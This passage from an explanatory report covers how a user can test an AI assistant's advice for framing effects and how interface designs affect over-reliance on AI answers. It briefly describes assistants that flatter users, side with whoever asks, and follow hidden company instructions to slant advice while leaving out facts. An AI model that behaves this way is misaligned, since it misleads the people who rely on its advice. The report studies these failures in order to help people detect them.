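Such instructions partly reduced the average preference for particular groups, but they moved individual decisions further from the ones the model made without the details. Even when the model had to consider only a cleaned-up version of the case within the conversation, the difference was 7.25. A fresh copy of the model that has never seen the details avoids the problem. For the same reason, the student should switch off any memory feature that carries information between conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gives another reason, which is that context from interactions often makes models more sycophantic.

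A single pair of answers isn't enough to show framing, because a model's answers vary by chance. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes that identical requests can produce different outputs even under settings that should prevent this. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five recent models 270 questions, ten times each. The share of questions with broadly consistent answers ranged from 89.6% for Qwen 3 to 97.4% for Llama 4. When *AI Financial Advice* (2026) repeated the same request for personal advice five times, most of the variation in the recommended amounts arose because the model wrote new advice each time.

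Zhang and colleagues found that answers disagreed 7% of the time within one wording and 34% of the time between opposite wordings. At those rates, roughly one in five of the disagreements between opposite wordings (7/34) could be due to chance. The student can reduce this uncertainty by asking five times in each wording and counting how many answers recommend quitting.

Suppose all five answers to the "60%" version say quit and none of the five answers to the "40%" version do. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the wording made no difference. There are 252 ways to choose which five of ten conversations contain the five recommendations to quit. Only two of them put all five under one wording:

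> p = 2 / 252 ≈ 0.008

Chance is an unlikely explanation for that. If the split is 4 to 1 against 1 to 4, there are 25 ways to get exactly that result and one way to get a more extreme one. The same number apply in the opposite direction:

> p = 2 × (25 + 1) / 252 ≈ 0.21

A split like this would appear about one time in five even if the wording had no effect. The table also lists two results in between.

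| "60%" wording: quit / don't | "40%" wording: quit / don't | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 0.008 |
| 5 / 0 | 1 / 4 | 0.048 |
| 5 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 0.21 |

Five conversations per wording can detect only a very strong effect. If an assistant recommended quitting in 80% of its answers to one wording and 20% to the other, the test would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 38% of the time. So an unclear result doesn't show that the wording has no effect on the advice. With ten conversations per wording, the same proportions (8 of 10 against 2 of 10) would give a p-value of about 0.02.

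*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on repeated questions about brands, found no established guidance on how many repetitions are enough. The student should fix the number in advance, because adding conversations until the result looks convincing makes a false alarm more likely. They should also decide how to count answers such as "it depends", since nearly all the changes in Zhang and colleagues' test involved such answers. A simple rule is to sort answers into two groups, "recommends quitting" and everything else.

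Even a clear difference may come from the rewording itself rather than the contrast between success and failure. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports that rewording a request for product recommendations changed the results more than repeating it did. To allow for this, Chandramouli and Gernand tested two paraphrases of each original scenario as well as the version with the opposite frame, with 30 new conversations for each version. The student could add five conversations using the wording "I'd have a 60% chance of doing well in the exam if I quit my job." If those answers match the first batch and differ from the "40%" batch, the frame is the more likely cause.

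A mirrored question about a quarrel tells the same story from the other person's side. One post in the collection that Klem and Peters used asks whether the writer was wrong to get angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the mirrored version, the mother asks about her child's anger. If the assistant tells each of them that they did nothing wrong, it is siding with whoever asks. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) lists this behavior among the established findings on sycophancy. The facts have to stay the same in both versions, because new facts can justify a different answer.

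### A slant that stays the same

The mirrored question can reveal advice that follows the user's wording, but it has a large limitation in that it can't reveal a slant that is present whatever the wording. For example, the tutoring company's assistant, which has instructions to bring up the benefits of full-time study, might recommend quitting in all ten conversations and never mention wages. The student would see 5 to 0 for quitting under both wordings and could easily mistake this consistency for good judgment.

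A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows. Several models answered each question 50 times, including difficult science questions with four options. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement and accuracy were positively correlated in every comparison, but only weakly or moderately (0.20 to 0.59). The 48% figure doesn't apply to everyday advice, because GPT-4.1 is an older model and the questions were hard. But with everyday advice too, repeating a question repeats whatever assumption or habit produced the answer.

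### Probabilities, premises and missing facts

Restating probabilities takes the least effort of the remaining steps. The student turns the 60% into "Of 100 students who quit, about 60 get a good result and 40 don't" and puts both figures in the question. This worked well for the models in FRAMEBENCH-HPS. The evidence that it helps human readers is indirect, and older research on people who saw both versions suggests that it won't help everyone equally.

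When a user asks for the opposite figure, it has to describe exactly the opposite outcome. The opposite of "a good result" is "no good result", which includes a mediocre pass, so a 40% chance of no good result isn't a 40% chance of failing. It also helps to ask for the same figure for the alternative. If 60% of students who quit their jobs get a good result, but 55% of those who keep their jobs do too, quitting looks much less valuable than the 60% alone suggests. These checks don't reveal an omitted consideration that has no probability attached, such as the rent.

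Next, the student lists the answer's premises and marks where each one came from, because an assistant can restate the user's own claim in more authoritative language. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in legal consultations, found that models could base their analysis on a client's version of events and build legal support for it without checking it. If the student wrote "my job is making me fall behind" and the assistant's first reason is that the job is harming their studies, that reason doesn't confirm the student's claim. Asking "What does my question take for granted?" may uncover more, although when researchers asked GPT-4o to challenge users' assumptions, its challenges were often superficial. Listing premises plausibly helps, but there is little direct evidence that it does, and like the logical check it resembles, it can't supply a fact that the answer omits.

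To look for omissions in an answer, a user can ask for the strongest opposing case and for any missing considerations. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes a pattern these requests might expose, in which a model, in its reasoning, lists only the advantages of the option it has chosen and ignores real trade-offs. The paper doesn't test whether a follow-up question corrects this.

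A model can write a persuasive case for almost anything, so a strong opposing case is weak evidence that the original advice was wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote arguments for all six rankings of the same three stocks. It also mentioned strengths of lower-ranked stocks before arguing for the top-ranked one, so an answer that mentions the other side isn't necessarily balanced. The student should look for new facts in the opposing case and ask whether any would change the decision. "You would lose your wages next month" might change it, but a more forceful version of a point they had already considered shouldn't. If hidden instructions or gaps in the model's knowledge keep a fact out of both answers, the student will need to hear it from someone else, such as a person who took the exam while working.

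Finally, the student checks one premise with a source other than the assistant. Checking every premise is rarely practical, so the student picks one that would change the decision if it were false. If the premise is "You will have enough time only if you quit", a colleague who might swap shifts is a better source than another chatbot.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people deal with false AI answers. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone can check an answer and still miss the error, or doubt it and follow it anyway. The review found that people relied less on wrong answers that cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete.

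That evidence supports making answers easier to check, but few of the experiments measured checking directly, and they studied errors rather than framing. The review also describes Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. An outside check could catch a mistake like that, but if a claim is true and one-sided, such as the 60% chance of a good result, the check would only confirm it.

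### Does a second model help?

Asking another company's assistant seems like an easy way to get an independent opinion, but different models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors are about equally large, we can calculate how many independent forecasters three correlated ones are worth:

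> three models: 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2
> three people, with a correlation of 0.2: 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 2.1

Consulting all three models was therefore only slightly better than consulting one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with majority votes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less often than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user with all 15 answers would have had no reliable way to tell which to believe.

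Models may make the same mistakes because they share training data, but also because some wrong options are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for the second cause and still concludes that estimated differences in how models were made predict how often they fail together. A different brand name is a poor sign of such differences. In one of the data sets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, from a baseline of about 60%.

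These results concern questions with right answers, and framing effects could spread across models differently. Gain–loss wording, though, evidently shifts different models in the same direction. All seven in Zhang and colleagues' test rated the same decision as riskier, on average, when the question mentioned failure. A student who pastes the "40%" question into a second assistant will probably get an answer skewed the same way, and two discouraging answers will look like independent confirmation.

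Asking a second model helps more when the slant is specific to one product. In the book experiment, all five models steered people about equally well when given the same instructions, which suggests that the instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Another company's assistant won't have the tutoring company's instructions, although it may have instructions of its own.

The second answer is most useful if the student includes both percentages in the question and leaves out the first assistant's answer and their own preference. The student should then compare the considerations in the two answers instead of counting recommendations. If only the second answer mentions the lost wages, the student has found an omission in the first, even if both recommend quitting.

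## Which designs reduce uncritical acceptance, and for whom?

Few people will check every answer, so developers and employers have looked for ways to build checking into the product. An interface can explain its advice, warn about errors, state how sure the system is, ask a question instead of giving a conclusion, or make users think before they accept advice. Much of the basic research, done between 2020 and 2023, used systems that picked one option from a short list. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that it is unclear how far such results extend to generative AI, which takes open-ended requests and can produce whole documents. Most of the experiments, old and new, measured whether people accepted wrong answers, so a design that did well in them can still leave users open to answers that are true but one-sided.

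### Making people think before they accept

The best-known experiment on cognitive forcing is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but on a quarter of the questions it chose the wrong ingredient to replace. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Three cognitive forcing versions were meant to make people think by having them decide first and then revise if they wished, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

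The analysis covered 199 people. When the AI was wrong, people removed the ingredient it had wrongly picked 64% of the time with the ordinary versions and 48% with the forcing versions. They removed the right one 8% of the time with the ordinary versions and 27% with forcing. People without any AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing restored less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing versions didn't differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answering first works better than a pause.

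Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. They removed the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with forcing and 56% without it. The improvement on the AI's mistakes must therefore have cost them something on the questions where it was right:

> gain where the AI was wrong: 0.25 × 19 ≈ 4.8 points overall
> loss where the AI was right: 4.8 − 1 = 3.8 points overall, or 3.8 / 0.75 ≈ 5 points on those questions

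These are adjusted averages, so the 5 points are approximate, but this is the same trade-off as in the earlier calculation about checking.

Suppose an assistant is wrong on 5 questions in 100, and a 30-second delay before each answer helps people as much as forcing did here. Over 100 questions, the delays add up to 50 minutes and prevent about one error (5 × 0.19). That could be worthwhile for prescriptions, but hardly for recipes. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, they did best with the versions they trusted and preferred least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine or law to be more willing to accept the extra effort, but consumers to abandon products that demand it.

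In a more recent trial, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted fault. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

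The assumptions exercise is especially relevant to framing because it could expose a presupposition. People who did it accepted fewer faulty plans than people who did the what-if exercise (p = 0.008). The paper's abstract says the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that it is better than no exercise. The test also treated each person's three verdicts on faulty plans as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

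In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, people who did the assumptions exercise had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45). The outcome may have been coded backwards, because this analysis reverses the order of all four groups and makes faulty plans easier to judge than sound ones, when the raw results show the opposite. If so, the corrected result would favor the assumptions exercise over no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues don't discuss the conflict, so an employer shouldn't rely on either version yet.

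Dropouts are another concern, because the researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, yet 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. Those who stayed may have been more patient. Among those who finished, the exercises made no clear difference to reported mental effort. People found the what-if exercise more helpful, although it had the worst raw results, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between such designs.

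One of the planted faults was a missing step, which is closer to an omitted consideration than to a false statement. The researchers didn't compare the exercises by type of fault, so we don't know whether either exercise helped people notice the missing step. GPT-4o also wrote the list of possible assumptions that people chose from. They could type their own, but if the list left out the assumption that mattered, they would have had to think of it without help.

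### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

Designers often hope that people will catch more errors if the system explains its reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with about 100 people in each version of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. People always saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short argument for the LSAT questions.

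Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence helped people even without an explanation. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw both reached 89%. Adding an explanation gave 88%, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions, but not on book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided.

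The LSAT questions are a useful test because they require the kind of reasoning that logic courses are supposed to teach. One of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for every wrong option, in the same tone as the explanations of the right ones. Reading these arguments evidently didn't prompt people to find the flaws in them. Similarly, in Danry and colleagues' headline experiment with GPT-3, a wrong verdict with an explanation made people believe false headlines more than the same verdict alone did.

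Bansal and colleagues also tested a version that explained the AI's second choice as well as its first when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they didn't make significantly better decisions, possibly because someone who doubts the AI still has to solve the problem. Of the older designs, this one comes closest to correcting an emphasis frame, because it adds a reason for the other side. But the question still had one right answer. The student deciding about the job might benefit more, because a single sentence about lost wages could supply what was missing.

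Explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI when they make its advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often people followed wrong advice depended on the difficulty of the maze and the explanation, and on the money at stake. The paper proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain. An explanation would therefore help when checking it is easier than doing the task, as when a person can trace a suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall.

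More recent results from tasks with checkable answers fit this account. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Some participants saw only part of the explanation, which was meant to make them think more. This group accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people in the baseline condition, but full explanations worked better still. Withholding information to make people think can therefore be worse than giving them something they can easily check.

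Advice about a job is harder to check than a path. An assistant could explain "You should quit" by pointing to twenty extra study hours, and the student could confirm the hours without learning anything about the wages. None of these experiments tested a format that would make omissions quick to spot, such as a fixed list of headings for time, money and alternatives, with a gap where the assistant had nothing to offer.

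### Questions in place of conclusions

An assistant could ask the student, "If quitting gives you enough time to study, does it follow that you should quit?" instead of saying that the argument is invalid. The student then has to judge the step. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* with about 200 people, who judged whether statements were logically flawed. People who received questions were more accurate than those who received ordinary AI explanations or no feedback.

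Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique based on this research. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them with their own users. Answering a question takes longer than reading a conclusion, and questions will probably annoy someone who wants a quick fact.

This design is the closest here to a built-in logic lesson, and its success suggests that people can recognize a bad inference when something directs their attention to it. Like the logical check described earlier, though, it won't reveal a missing fact. The system also chooses which question to ask, and that choice can frame the decision. "What would you live on?" and "How would you use the extra twenty hours?" are both reasonable, but they steer the student toward opposite answers, and the second nearly presupposes that the student will quit.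 The experiment measured how well people judged flawed statements, so it doesn't show whether a slanted series of questions would influence people less than slanted advice.

### Warnings

The simplest measure is a line under the chat window that reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In their review, Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Students who saw this warning didn't follow ChatGPT's advice significantly less than those who saw no warning. In another experiment in the review, information about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

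A general warning appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it gives people a reason to trust everything slightly less but doesn't help them decide which answer to check. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested more specific warnings about a slanted writing assistant, and those failed too.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings help. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card described a risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some people got cards organized around health risks, and some also got cards about how the models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

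The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards reduced it more than general ones, while the explanations of how models work had no clear additional effect. The researchers had expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use a language model, but confidence didn't change significantly (3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards). In written comments, many people said they should be careful, but few mentioned what they would check or how.

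This is evidence about attitudes only, because nobody had to accept or reject a piece of advice. People who had just read a series of cards about AI's faults may also have felt they were supposed to report less trust. Reading the cards takes much more time than glancing at a disclaimer, and ordinary users could skip them.

One card did illustrate a framing problem. In its example, a user mentions a partner, and the AI's reply assumes the partner is a husband. One participant wrote that some replies had seemed fine until the card pointed out the fault. The experiment didn't test whether people could find an unwarranted assumption in a new answer, which is what they would need to do in practice.

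Warnings may work better when they describe where an AI system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people catch a system's errors in three kinds of task. A similar warning about framing could read, "This assistant's advice may change if you ask about the chance of failure instead of success." The tests on models support that statement, but whether it would help users is unknown.

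Companies can also let people see a system fail. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, which paid 50 cents per success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. This 6-cent drop looks small, because if participants had expected the success rate they saw to continue, the chance to use the tool would have lost about 20 cents in value (0.50 × (0.9 − 0.5)). The comparison is rough, since success also depended on participants' own prompts. Seeing failures reduced use of the tool overall, but the experiment didn't test whether people became better at identifying a particular bad result.

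### Saying how sure the system is

A confidence score can vary from answer to answer, so people can use it to decide which ones to check. The beer review results show people can use such scores well, though that experiment can't separate the benefit of the score from the benefit of the recommendation. In the meal experiment, a message giving the AI's confidence when it was uncertain made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone.

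Chat assistants make uncritical acceptance harder to reduce, because a fluent answer can sound certain even when the model's confidence is low. Blanchard and colleagues report that matching the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy. They also cite a trial by Bo and colleagues, in which people answered LSAT questions and estimated quantities with advice from a language model. The trial tested a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to Zhou and colleagues, measures like these can reduce over-reliance, but the effect varies with the task and the user.

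A confidence score reflects how certain an assistant is of the facts it states, so an answer that omits other relevant facts can still score high. For example, an assistant can be almost certain that quitting a job frees twenty hours a week, and be right, while leaving out the lost wages. A high score would then make the one-sided answer more persuasive. The score can also be framed, since "60% confident" and "a 40% chance that this is wrong" are equivalent. Giving both figures would at least avoid adding a new frame.

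### Who benefits?

Some of these measures seem to help people who already like to think things through more than they help others. Buçinca and colleagues checked for this by splitting their participants at the median score for need for cognition. The table shows how participants responded, in percent, when the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | High need for cognition: ordinary | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary | Low: forcing |
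|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's mistake | 77 | 57 | 50 | 37 |
| Made a different mistake | 16 | 15 | 38 | 39 |
| Chose correctly | 8 | 29 | 9 | 26 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 20 points among people high in need for cognition and by 13 points among the others, but only the first drop was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups. These figures are weak support for that reasonable worry, because a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. If the published averages are treated as independent, the 7-point difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 11 points. Correct choices rose by similar amounts in both groups, 21 and 17 points.

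The advantage was clearer on the harder task, which was to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people high in need for cognition went from 2% to 11% correct, while the others went from 3% to about 6%, which was not a significant rise. Forcing may get most people to notice an error, but they still need skill or patience to find a better answer.

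In the table, people who enjoyed thinking (those high in need for cognition) copied the AI's mistakes more often than the others did, with or without forcing, while the others made more mistakes of their own. The results therefore don't simply divide people into careful ones who resist the AI and careless ones who follow it. People who enjoyed thinking also trusted and liked the forcing versions less than the ordinary ones, while the others rated them about the same. *To Trust or to Think* suggests giving stricter versions to people who are less inclined to think hard, since they might benefit more and still accept them. An employer who did this would have to test employees' personalities, which many would resent.

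Other experiments give some support to the worry about inequality. De Jong and colleagues found that people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations. A larger experiment on skepticism toward ChatGPT's answers, mentioned in Communications of the ACM, showed a similar pattern.

Zhou and colleagues' results are more mixed. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The risk cards reduced trust more in this less-informed group, bringing it closer to the level of better-informed participants. But only people with more knowledge became more confident in their decisions, and people low in need for cognition became less confident.

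Whether that loss of confidence is harmful depends on whether the confidence was justified. A person who is wrongly sure when to rely on a chatbot may be better off with some doubt. The experiment can't show whether the confidence was justified, because it didn't measure anyone's actual decisions. It also measured knowledge of AI with only two questions, and the comparisons between groups were exploratory. The paper reports three of ten such tests as significant, but only the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for ten tests, which requires a p-value below 0.005.

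None of these experiments compared how different groups responded to two framings of the same advice, so the gap in benefits between groups could be smaller or larger for frames. It could well be larger for forcing and questions. In the meal experiment, people could look at the picture again to find the ingredient the AI had missed. A student who waits 30 seconds for advice has to think of the wages without such help, and people who like to think a question through may be more likely to do so.

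Measures that change the answer require less effort from the user. If an assistant states both the 60% and the 40%, the student sees both whether or not they enjoy thinking. Similarly, an assistant could always include the main drawback of whatever it recommends. People would still differ in how well they use the added information, and someone has to decide which drawback is the main one. But a developer can make that decision once and test it, whereas with a forcing step every user has to find the missing consideration every time.
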